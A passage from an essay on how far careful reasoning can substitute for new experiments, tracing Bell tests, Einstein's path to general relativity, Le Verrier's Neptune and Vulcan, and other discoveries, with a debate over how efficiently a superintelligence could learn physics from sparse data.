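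Ten years later, Aspect, Grangier and Roger (1982), in *Experimental Realization of Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen-Bohm Gedankenexperiment*, measured S almost exactly as in the formula above. They found S = 2.697 ± 0.015, and quantum mechanics predicted 2.70 ± 0.05 for their equipment. The prediction was below 2.83 because real polarisers and lenses are imperfect.

These experiments left two main loopholes. The detectors missed most of the photons, so the pairs they recorded might have been unrepresentative. The polarisers also stayed in one position throughout each run, which left time for an unknown signal to carry information about one polariser's setting to the other side.

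*Experimental Test of Bell's Inequalities Using Time-Varying Analyzers* (Aspect, Dalibard and Roger, 1982) addressed the signalling loophole. On each side, a switch redirected the light between two polarisers about every 10 billionths of a second, less than the 40 billionths of a second light needed to travel between the two sides. The results still exceeded Bell's limit by five standard deviations. But the switching was nearly regular, so the settings were predictable in principle.

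Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes in a single experiment in Delft, using electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. The equipment chose each setting at random and recorded each result within the 4.27 microseconds that light takes to cover that distance. A third station signalled when the electrons had become entangled. The team counted every trial that followed a signal, so missed detections could not bias the sample.

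The signals were rare, and the team obtained only 245 trials in 220 hours. They found S = 2.42 ± 0.20, compared with an expected 2.30 ± 0.07. A local hidden-variable theory would produce a violation at least this large with probability 0.039. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, but other groups soon supported it. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports that two of them found violations with widely separated photons less than three months later. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) awarded Alain Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger the Nobel Prize in Physics for their experiments with entangled photons.

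One loophole can never be closed completely. Some cause in the distant past might have fixed both the photons' instructions and the experimenters' choice of settings. In 2017 a group used the colour of starlight to choose the settings, so any such cause must have acted about 600 years ago or earlier. An earlier cause remains possible because everything in the universe shares a past in the big bang. Most people would find a conspiracy on this scale hard to believe, and the same suspicion could undermine any randomised drug trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is less dismissive, and mentions continuing criticism of the experiments that claim to close the other two loopholes.

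### Whether a better reasoner could have skipped the experiment

Bell's argument turned a dispute about the nature of reality into a question about one number, S, and experimenters could use it to work out which angles to use. But a world in which S never exceeds 2 is as free of contradiction as one in which it reaches 2.83. Physicists were in much the same position as the reasoner with two theories that fit the existing data equally well, so they needed a new observation to decide.

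Someone might object that the two outcomes were never equally likely, because quantum mechanics had succeeded for 40 years and a better reasoner would have trusted it. Many physicists did trust it, and Clauser recalled that Richard Feynman threw him out of his office for proposing to waste time and money on the test. But Clauser himself told Caltech that he had bet on Einstein, two dollars against one from the physicist Yakir Aharonov, and lost.

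The reply is partly right, since anyone who trusted quantum mechanics would have made the correct prediction. But that trust rested on earlier experiments, not on thought alone. Aspect points out that the conflict appears only in very unusual situations, which nobody had investigated by the end of the 1960s. There was also reason to trust locality, because special relativity, another very successful theory, seemed to support it. And Bell explicitly allowed that the quantum predictions might hold only when experimenters fixed the settings well in advance.

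A confident reasoner would still have learned something from the test. Suppose it started with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of quantum mechanics over local hidden variables. Allowing for faulty equipment, it might expect a clear violation of Bell's limit with probability 0.9 if quantum mechanics is right and 0.05 if local hidden variables exist. Seeing the violation would multiply the odds by 18, to 342 to 1. The probability that local hidden variables exist would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

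Trust in quantum mechanics became a better guide after the first results. In 1980 Bell wrote that he found it hard to believe the theory would work so well with existing detectors and then fail badly with better ones. The Delft experiment confirmed his expectation 35 years later.

Better reasoning could have saved much more time before 1964. The proof that S can't exceed 2 needs only school algebra, and physicists in 1935 already had the quantum mechanics needed to derive the figure of 2.83. A good enough reasoner could have found Bell's theorem then and noticed von Neumann's false assumption. A 1930s laboratory might have struggled to run the test, which depends on counting single photons, but for most of the 37 years nobody knew which experiment to run.

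### The interpretations that remain

The experiments count against theories that combine locality with results fixed in advance, but they did not show that Einstein was wrong to call quantum mechanics incomplete. In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, which the wave function leaves out. The theory survives because it is not local. A measurement on one particle can instantly affect another far away. As Garisto notes, it makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, so it also predicts the violations that experimenters found. Einstein rejected it because it was not local.

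Clauser and Shimony (1978) concluded that physicists must either abandon realism, the view that things have definite properties whether or not anyone observes them, or drastically revise their concept of space and time. Physicists still disagree about what to give up. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 1,100 researchers, which asked for their preferred interpretation:

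| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A particle has no definite properties until someone measures them | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wave function describes only what people know | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result happens, each in a different branch of the universe | 15% |
| Bohmian | Particles follow definite paths, which a wave guides | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | Wave functions occasionally collapse without any measurement | 4% |

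Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct. The first four broadly predict the same results, so a Bell test can't distinguish between them. Robert Spekkens, who studies the foundations of quantum theory, expects the correct interpretation to stand out by being more coherent than its rivals, which would be a matter for internal verification. Spontaneous collapse, however, changes the equation that governs the wave function, and sufficiently sensitive experiments could detect the change. Some physicists argued in 2025 that the measured speed of particles tunnelling through a barrier did not fit Bohm's theory. If the theory's predictions do differ there, experiment could decide that question too.

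## General relativity: how much was reached from little data

In the dispute over quantum mechanics, a better reasoner could have found the decisive experiment sooner but would still have needed its result. People who think a powerful mind could manage with few experiments usually point instead to general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in November 1915. It replaced Newton's force of attraction with the curvature of space and time. Einstein worked on it for eight years without running an experiment, and only one known measurement clearly disagreed with Newton's theory. Astronomers first confirmed one of general relativity's new predictions in 1919.

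### What earlier experiments had supplied

Einstein started from two large bodies of experimental results. The first concerned mass. A body's inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. If these are m_i and m_g, a body near the Earth falls with acceleration

a = (m_g / m_i) × g

so all bodies fall alike only if the ratio is the same for all of them. Galileo's tied stones could not establish this, because they leave open whether lead falls faster than wood. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, which uses Einstein's work to argue that language models cannot make such discoveries, gives the record of measurements. Newton confirmed the equality to one part in a thousand using pendulums, Laplace to one part in ten million, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös to one part in a billion.

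Eötvös hung weights of different materials from a beam suspended by a fine wire. Gravity acts on their gravitational mass, while the outward push from the Earth's rotation acts on their inertial mass. If the ratio of the two masses had differed between materials, the beam would have turned and twisted the wire.

The second body of results concerned electricity, magnetism and light. Maxwell's equations, which summarised decades of experiments, contain a fixed speed of light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for changes in that speed caused by the Earth's motion and found none. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 made the constant speed of light a basic principle, which implies that no influence can travel faster than light. But Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. Einstein therefore had good reason to look for a new theory of gravity, although almost all measurements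 of gravity agreed with Newton's.

Newton's theory also limited what the replacement could be, because any new theory had to give almost the same results for nearly everything astronomers had measured in the solar system.

### From a falling observer to a draft theory

In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof would not feel their own weight. Anything they let go of would float beside them, since all bodies fall equally fast. Conversely, in a closed lift accelerating upwards through empty space, a dropped ball would hit the floor just as it does on Earth. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small lift could distinguish this acceleration from gravity, an idea now called the equivalence principle.

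This thought experiment led to a new prediction that gravity should bend light, because a beam crossing the accelerating lift follows a curved path relative to the walls. The argument relies on the measured equality of inertial and gravitational mass. If lead fell even slightly faster than wood on Earth, the person in the lift could drop one of each and tell whether the lift was at rest on Earth or accelerating in space. The argument also extends to light, although the measurements covered only solid bodies.

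To turn the principle into a theory, Einstein needed the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had developed in the nineteenth century. He learned it from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Its central object is the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point that gives the distances and times between neighbouring points. Einstein wanted equations for the metric that would hold however people chose to label points in space and time. The philosopher James Weatherall told Quanta Magazine (2018) that such labels "are something about us, not something about the world".

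In 1912 Einstein and Grossmann wrote down equations very close to the final ones, but then rejected them. *Why did Einstein Reject the November Tensor in 1912-1913* (2019) quotes the reason Einstein later gave his friend Michele Besso. Einstein and Grossmann had wrongly believed that the equations violated the conservation laws and did not give Newton's law as an approximation. Einstein had assumed that only one of the ten numbers describing the gravitational field varies around a body like the Sun. Others vary as well, but they have almost no effect on slow-moving objects, so Newton's law still holds approximately. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) estimates that his misjudgement delayed him by almost three years.

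In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a draft theory whose equations held only in some coordinate systems. Einstein and Besso used it to calculate an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers put at about 45 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) recounts that Einstein got 1,821 arcseconds and wrote "independently checked" beside it. He had made the Sun ten times too heavy, and because the formula squares the mass, his answer was 100 times too large. With the right mass, the draft theory gives 18 arcseconds.

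Einstein kept the theory anyway. Janssen and Renn think this was rational, since explaining less than half the drift was disappointing but not fatal. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, adds that Einstein wrongly believed the draft theory could treat a rotating observer as at rest. He had checked this in 1913, made several mistakes, including a wrong sign, and got the answer he wanted. Besso's notes from August 1913 suggest that he warned Einstein. Einstein was still defending the theory to the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita in the spring of 1915, and found the error only when he repeated the calculation that autumn.

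Most of this delay came from faulty algebra and an unexamined assumption. A more careful reasoner could have corrected both without new data and might have had general relativity by 1913. This is the best evidence in the story for what reasoning alone can do. But Einstein misjudged his own work for two years, and reasoning alone did not change his mind. He later listed the figure of 18 arcseconds among his reasons for giving up the draft theory.

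### The Mercury calculation

Einstein returned to the equations of 1912 and presented four papers in November 1915, on the 4th, 11th, 18th and 25th. The last contained the final equations,

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes matter and energy. The third paper was about Mercury.

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly shifts around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 arcseconds of this shift per century but leaves 45 ± 5 unexplained. According to *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015), almost nobody except Einstein thought this called for a new theory of gravity. Astronomers looked instead for unseen matter near the Sun, such as a planet they called Vulcan.

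If x is one divided by Mercury's distance from the Sun and φ is its angle around the Sun, Einstein's equation for the orbit is

(dx/dφ)² = 2A/B² + (α/B²)x − x² + αx³

A and B depend on the planet's energy and angular momentum, and α is 2GM/c², where G is Newton's constant, M is the Sun's mass and c is the speed of light. Newton's theory has every term except the last. That term is tiny because α is only about 3 kilometres, but it stops the ellipse from closing exactly. In each orbit, the perihelion moves forward by

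6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how stretched it is. The calculation for Mercury is short:

- GM/c² for the Sun is 1.477 kilometres, so the top of the fraction contributes 6π × 1.477 = 27.8 kilometres.
- a is 57.9 million kilometres and e is 0.206, so a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million kilometres.
- Dividing gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit.
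- Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 = 43 arcseconds.

Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. The draft theory's formula has the same form but gives a result 5/12 as large, which is the 18 arcseconds.

By Garber's condition, the already known anomaly in Mercury's orbit supports general relativity only if Einstein did not build the theory to fit it. He had hoped to explain the anomaly since at least 1907, and it was one reason he turned against his draft theory. But he chose the new equations for other reasons and could not have known they would give 43 arcseconds per century.

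Astronomers had reported unexplained perihelion shifts of 11 arcseconds for the Earth and 9 for Mars, but Einstein's formula gives only 4 and 1. Einstein replied that these figures deserved little weight because the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit is hard to locate. He was right, but a reasoner who relies on old data has to make many such judgements.

### Nordström's rival theory

In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory that shows how much a reasoner could work out from the other requirements. It describes gravity with one number at each point instead of ten. It agrees with special relativity, conserves energy and momentum, and makes inertial and gravitational mass equal. *An overview of field theories of gravity* (2024) reports that Einstein called it and his own draft theory the only satisfactory ones. *The Einstein-Nordström Theory* (2012) reports that in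 January 1914 Einstein described Nordström's theory as more natural, though he still had confidence in his own.

The theories differ in what they predict for Mercury and for starlight that grazes the Sun:

| | Mercury's extra shift per century | Bending of starlight |
|---|---|---|
| Nordström's theory (1913) | 7 arcseconds backwards | none |
| Einstein's draft theory (1913) | 18 arcseconds forwards | about 0.85 arcseconds |
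| General relativity (1915) | 43 arcseconds forwards | 1.7 arcseconds |

Light does not bend in Nordström's theory because, as *Scalar Gravitation and Extra Dimensions* explains, gravity there acts on a quantity that is zero for light. The lift argument still holds in this theory, but it applies only to a small region. Adding up its effect along the whole path of a ray past the Sun gives about 0.85 arcseconds of bending. The curvature of space across the larger region makes a separate contribution, which is another 0.85 arcseconds in general relativity, zero in the draft theory, and −0.85 in Nordström's theory. The lift argument is compatible with all three totals because the occupant of one small lift cannot detect this contribution.

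Einstein also objected to Nordström's theory on philosophical grounds. He wanted inertia to arise from the other matter in the universe, an idea he took from Ernst Mach, and in Nordström's theory it did not. But the draft theory failed on rotation too, and physicists later concluded that general relativity does not fully satisfy Mach's idea either. So the preference led Einstein towards the right theory but was not a reliable test of it.

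In 1913 Mercury's orbit did not settle the matter, because both theories predicted it wrongly and unseen matter might have explained the difference. By late November 1915 it strongly favoured general relativity. Suppose Nordström's theory was true and unseen matter explained the rest of Mercury's motion. Nobody knew how much unseen matter there was, so the unexplained shift could have been anything from, say, 0 to 150 arcseconds. The chance of it falling within 5 arcseconds of Einstein's 43 would have been 10/150, or one in 15. General relativity made such a value nearly certain without any unseen matter. If the two theories started at even odds, matching this decades-old measurement would have moved the odds to about 15 to 1 in favour of general relativity.

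### The 1919 eclipse

Starlight gave a cleaner test, because in Nordström's theory gravity doesn't bend light at all, so unseen matter could not explain any bending. Astronomers could see stars close to the Sun only during a total eclipse, when they could compare the stars' apparent positions with their usual ones. Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe for the eclipse of 29 May 1919. The best photographs from Brazil gave a bending of 1.98 arcseconds, and those from Príncipe gave 1.61. These measurements were rough, but much closer to Einstein's 1.7 than to 0.85 or zero. Radio telescopes have since confirmed Einstein's figure far more precisely.

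Einstein had been pressing for this test for years. In August 1913 he urged the Berlin astronomer Erwin Freundlich to attempt it, and pointed out that it could distinguish his theory from Nordström's. Freundlich travelled to Crimea for an eclipse in August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained him. A good measurement there would have found about twice the bending that the draft theory predicted, and Einstein would have learned that the theory was wrong a year before he worked it out himself.

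### The argument from Einstein

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that general relativity was "clearly correct" before the eclipse because it already explained Mercury's orbit. In their view, scientists insist on new observations to guard against hindsight bias and cheating colleagues, and a reasoner without those weaknesses could give old data its full weight. They conclude that an eight-year wait for the eclipse test did not delay any real progress.

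Their point about old data is sound, but "clearly correct" seems too strong for odds like 15 to 1. Someone who thought Einstein's equations much more natural than their rivals could reasonably have been more confident. The figure of eight years is harder to defend. Only three and a half years passed between the finished theory and the eclipse, so the count apparently starts in 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of 0.83 arcseconds. For more than half of those eight years, the theory was unfinished and its prediction was wrong, so a successful eclipse expedition would have been very useful.

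They also suggest that a civilisation with space flight could have tested the theory in less than a day with clocks on satellites. Such a test would count heavily against Newton's theory. But gravity slows clocks by practically the same amount in Nordström's theory, the draft theory and general relativity, so the test would not have shown which of the three was right.

Yudkowsky had made a more general argument in 2007, in *Einstein's Arrogance*. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the eclipse results contradicted his theory, Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends Einstein's confidence with a calculation. Picking the one correct theory out of 100 million with more than even confidence takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 27 halvings reduce 100 million to less than one. With only 20 bits, about 100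 wrong theories would still pass. Someone who arrives at the right equations must therefore already have a great deal of evidence for them, since it would be a strange coincidence to have just enough to notice the theory but too little to trust it.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists wrongly think they are right, so Einstein might just have been lucky. The draft theory supports Hanson, because in 1913 Einstein had nearly the same evidence and similar confidence but picked the wrong equations. Yudkowsky's argument is useful to someone who already knows that a theory is true and wonders how its inventor found it, but much less useful to the inventor, who doesn't yet know whether it is true.

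By the same arithmetic, narrowing 100 million theories to the three in the table takes about 25 bits, and choosing among those three takes about 1.6 more. On these figures, Einstein got well over nine-tenths of the information needed to pick out one theory from old experiments and careful thought. But someone who stopped there and chose at random among the three would still be wrong two times out of three.

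In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that Einstein narrowed the possible theories so far by studying the known laws of physics, working out what they had in common, and looking for a law of gravity with the same character. Yudkowsky stresses that this was still learning from data. The essay overstated the case by saying that Einstein made no mistakes that needed further evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out the draft theory and its failure to account for Mercury's orbit, and Yudkowsky replied, "Correction accepted." Yudkowsky also warns in the essay that people remember those who reached the truth first on little evidence and tend to forget those who tried the same thing and failed.

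### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's boldest claim comes from *That Alien Message*, a short story from the same year. In it, people have an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture. Earth's best minds study it for ten years before a second picture arrives, and more follow. From these few pictures, they work out the physics of the universe the pictures came from.

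Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that there are limits, since one bit of data cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks they are far beyond anything people have achieved. His standard is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all by Bayes' rule. It is an ideal that no real machine could carry out in full.

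New data is important in the story itself. After years of work, two theories of the first picture remain. In one, the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other, it is the output of a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to decide between them. The third picture then requires a major revision of the winning theory.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied to the apple claim. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving side by side. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, that force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory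 in the 1790s, but only with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

titotal adds that many other theories would fit the video. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is Einstein's lift again. For Einstein, the resemblance between gravity and acceleration was a clue, because he knew from astronomy that gravity also holds the planets in their orbits. A reasoner with only the video would have no reason to think that there were two things to compare. To arrive at Newton's theory, it would have to suppose that an object some 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lay out of view.

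The post includes pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to study, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that made them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so readers could not find evidence of either theory in the pictures, however long they studied them.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reasonably reply that general relativity may not be much more complicated than Newton's theory to a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as people find flat geometry, and would then deserve a fair share of the initial probability. They can also reply that light might be more informative than the apple's fall. The colours and reflections on a real apple depend on electromagnetism, which could lead to special relativity and then to gravity, roughly as it did for Einstein. But an ordinary camera reduces the light at each point to three brightness values, which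 discards nearly all the detail that physicists used.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. Much of the disagreement is about what it means to consider a theory. If it means giving the theory any probability at all, the claim is true, but the video isn't needed, because Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some probability before any data. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean a fairly high probability, and on that reading the objections seem right, because three frames don't contain enough information to favor general relativity over the many simpler theories that fit them.

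titotal accepts that no real AI would have so little to work with. An AI that started with the physics journals of 1912 would have had Eötvös's measurements, Maxwell's equations and Mercury's orbit. titotal expects that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists could find the laws "way, way faster" than they did.

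## Neptune, Vulcan and the record of theory-led and experiment-led discovery

The astronomers who blamed unseen matter for the drift in Mercury's orbit had a good precedent in the discovery of Neptune. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the motion of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of his predicted position. In 1859 he used the same reasoning to infer another planet, Vulcan, from Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. In other physics discoveries, theory has sometimes been decades ahead of observation and sometimes decades behind.

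### Le Verrier's two planets

Uranus strayed from its predicted path for decades after William Herschel discovered it in 1781. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists explanations astronomers considered, including inaccurate older observations, a comet impact, drag from a thin medium and a massive moon. None of these fitted the records, so either Newton's law of gravity changed at great distances from the Sun or there was another planet.

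Le Verrier never doubted Newton. But the motion of Uranus did not fully determine the new planet's orbit, because a heavy planet far away has much the same effect as a lighter one nearby. He got round this with the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun with no accepted physical basis. Taking the Earth's distance as 1, the rule is

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

For Uranus, n is 6 and the rule gives 19.6, close to the true 19.2. It gives 38.8 for the next planet out. Le Verrier started from a distance of about 38 and looked for the orbit that left the smallest errors in the position of Uranus.

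Few astronomers wanted to search for the planet. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, received a letter from Le Verrier asking him to look. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new chart and found a star that was not on it. By the next night the object had moved. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude of 325°58′, and the planet was at 326°57′.

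The discovery of Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position was strong evidence for his explanation. If Newton's law had been wrong and an unrelated planet had been somewhere in the band of sky where planets move, the chance of finding it that close to his prediction would have been 2 in 360, or 1 in 180.

The rest of the prediction was much worse. Le Verrier's planet had an average distance of 36 astronomical units from the Sun and an orbit of 217 years, whereas Neptune's figures are 30 and 165. He also made it about twice as heavy as it is. The Harvard astronomer Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident". Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes Le Verrier's defence that he had put the planet a little too far away and made it a little too heavy, so the two errors cancelled, but that nothing could have compensated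 for a wrong direction. Le Verrier was right, and Peirce's phrase gives the calculation too little credit. Neptune had disturbed Uranus noticeably only from 1812 to 1842, so astronomers could work out from the data where Neptune was in those years but not the shape of its whole orbit.

Astronomers could have found Neptune a little earlier by reasoning better about existing records. James Challis was searching for the planet at Cambridge that summer, guided partly by the calculations of a young mathematician, John Couch Adams. He recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August without recognising it. As Krajnović recounts, Challis began to compare the two nights' lists but stopped at the 39th star, and Neptune was number 49. Anyone who had compared ten more stars could have discovered the planet six weeks before Galle did, without further observations.

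In 1859 Le Verrier turned to Mercury. He had 21 accurate timings of the planet crossing the face of the Sun, made between 1697 and 1848, and some disagreed with his calculations by minutes. When he added 38 arcseconds per century to the drift of Mercury's orbit, they all fitted to within about a second. A tenth more mass in Venus would also have produced the extra drift, but it would have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis by more than the observations allowed. Le Verrier concluded that there was a planet inside Mercury's orbit or, since nobody had seen one cross the Sun, a swarm of smaller bodies.

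That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, inspected his instruments and reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences. Astronomers looked for Vulcan at eclipses until 1908. Two experienced observers thought they had seen it in 1878, but the positions they reported did not match. General relativity then explained the drift without Vulcan. In *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager*, Steffl, Cunningham and colleagues (2013) examined pictures from two NASA spacecraft and concluded that no body more than 5.7 kilometres across remains in the region where small bodies could have stable orbits.

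Le Verrier wrote in 1846 that astronomers should change the law of gravity only as a last resort, after ruling out every other cause. This policy led to the right answer for Uranus and the wrong one for Mercury. In *Michael Nielsen* (2026), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that nobody could have known in advance which planet's orbit required a new law, so scientists had to pursue both new laws and other causes. He adds that most anomalies have dull causes. When two Pioneer spacecraft were found slightly off course, some people hoped for a new theory of gravity, but the accepted explanation is that the craft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other.

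Nielsen's claim is a little too strong. A planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have been easy to see during an eclipse, so after repeated failed searches, a careful reasoner could have given Vulcan low odds by 1900. But the failed searches did not show what else could explain Mercury's orbit. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that the orbit would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. The correct explanation did turn out to be a change to the law of gravity, but a different one from Hall's, which the Moon's motion later ruled out.

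Observation can also mislead by appearing to confirm a wrong prediction. Percival Lowell used small leftover errors in the orbit of Uranus to predict a ninth planet about seven times as heavy as the Earth, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about six degrees from one of Lowell's positions. This seemed to repeat the discovery of Neptune, but the match was a coincidence. After astronomers discovered Pluto's moon in 1978, they could work out Pluto's mass, which is only about a five-hundredth of the Earth's and far too small to affect Uranus. The errors in Uranus's orbit disappeared once Voyager 2 had provided a better figure for Neptune's mass.

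### Theory before observation

In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and special relativity, but it had unwanted solutions with negative energy. Dirac first suggested that these were connected with protons, the only positively charged particles then known. Other physicists showed by calculation alone that the positively charged particle in his theory must have the same mass as the electron, which is about 1,800 times lighter than a proton. In 1931 Dirac accepted this and predicted an "anti-electron".

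Carl Anderson found the particle, now called the positron, in 1932. He was photographing the tracks of cosmic rays in a magnetic field at Caltech, and one track curved like a positive particle's but was far too long for a proton of that energy. Anderson was not testing Dirac's theory, so physicists would have discovered the positron in 1932 even if Dirac had never written his equation, though they would not have known why it existed.

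The Higgs boson took much longer to find. In 1964 Peter Higgs, François Englert and others proposed a field that gives some fundamental particles their mass. The idea implied a new particle but did not fix its mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range. They found it at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012, with a mass about 133 times that of a proton. For most of those 48 years, physicists also had rival theories that explained the masses without such a particle, and better reasoning could not have shown which kind of theory was true.

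Other predictions seemed just as well founded but have not been confirmed. Supersymmetry gives every known particle a heavier partner. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some of these partners, because partners of about the right mass would explain why the Higgs boson is so light, but it has found none. The partners may be too heavy for the collider to produce, so the theory has not been ruled out, but the argument that they should be within reach is now much weaker.

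Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow's 1974 theory, the simplest to unify the electromagnetic force with the two nuclear forces, failed more clearly. It was elegant, and it explained why the charges of the proton and the electron exactly cancel. It also implied that protons decay after about 10³⁰ years on average. Physicists could test this because 3,000 tonnes of water contain about 10³³ protons, so roughly 1,000 of them should decay each year. They began running detectors of that size in the early 1980s and found no decays, and the average lifetime for the expected kind of decay is now known to exceed 10³⁴ years. More complicated unified theories allow longer lifetimes and remain unconfirmed. In 1987, physicists using one of the detectors, Kamiokande in Japan, discovered neutrinos from an exploding star.

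### Observation before theory

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while passing electricity through a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. The tube was wrapped in black card, but a fluorescent screen nearby began to glow, which no theory had led him to expect. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 discoveries, gives X-rays as an example of a supposed accident that a new tool made possible, and argues that other researchers with the same tool could have found the same thing. That is partly right, but such tubes had been in laboratories for about 20 years. In 1890 a physicist in Philadelphia even made an X-ray photograph by accident, but like Challis he did not see the importance of his observation, and he put the photograph away without knowing what it was.

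The discovery of superconductivity also followed from a new technique. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes liquefied helium in 1908, which allowed him to cool metals to within a few degrees of absolute zero. Some physicists expected a metal's electrical resistance to fall smoothly at such temperatures, while Lord Kelvin had suggested that it would rise without limit as the electrons froze in place. In 1911 the resistance of mercury suddenly dropped to nothing at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Physicists had no adequate theory of this until 1957, although Einstein, Feynman and many others had tried to find one.

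In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM in Zurich found superconductivity in a copper-oxide ceramic at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, when the previous record was 23. Within months other groups had passed 90 degrees with a related material. Bednorz and Müller won the 1987 Nobel Prize for "superconductivity in ceramic materials", according to the official list *All Nobel Prizes in Physics*. Forty years later, physicists still have no agreed theory of how these materials work.

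Two teams measured the brightness of distant exploding stars to find out how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. In 1998 they reported, to their surprise, that the expansion was speeding up. The stars were fainter, and therefore further away, than they would be if the expansion were slowing.

A much better reasoner would have done better with some of these discoveries than with others. By 1986 physicists had known the equations that govern electrons and atomic nuclei for about 60 years, so in principle they could have calculated the behaviour of copper oxides. In practice the calculation was too large. If each of 300 electrons can point up or down, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods might get round this, since a reasoner rarely needs to track every combination. By contrast, Einstein's equations for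 the expansion of the universe allow a constant that speeds up the expansion if it is positive. The equations are equally consistent if the constant is negative or zero, so no calculation from them alone could have given its value.

### The failures that lists leave out

Anyone who judges theory by its famous successes will overestimate it because of survivorship bias. If theorists make 100 confident predictions and 20 come true, but textbooks describe those 20 and leave out most of the others, readers will think that theorists are nearly always right. The same bias makes Neptune much better known than Vulcan.

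Prizes make the bias worse. Inside Science reports that about two-thirds of physics Nobel Prizes have gone to experimentalists and one-third to theorists, and that the Nobel committee said it refused to honour relativity because nobody had proved it. The citation for Englert and Higgs's 2013 prize, as reproduced in *Nobel Prize in Physics*, mentions the experiments that had confirmed their idea. A theorist whose prediction fails gets no prize, so the one-third share doesn't measure how often theorists are right. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* reports that scientists have abandoned only 1 per cent of more than 750 major discoveries. That figure probably understates how often scientists abandon ideas, because those they soon abandoned are unlikely to be on a list of major discoveries.

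The same bias makes experiment look more reliable than it is. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos from a laboratory near Geneva had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Most of their colleagues did not believe it, because special relativity had passed so many tests. The error turned out to come mainly from a loose cable. In this case, reasoning from old evidence was more reliable than the new observation.

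### Counts of major discoveries

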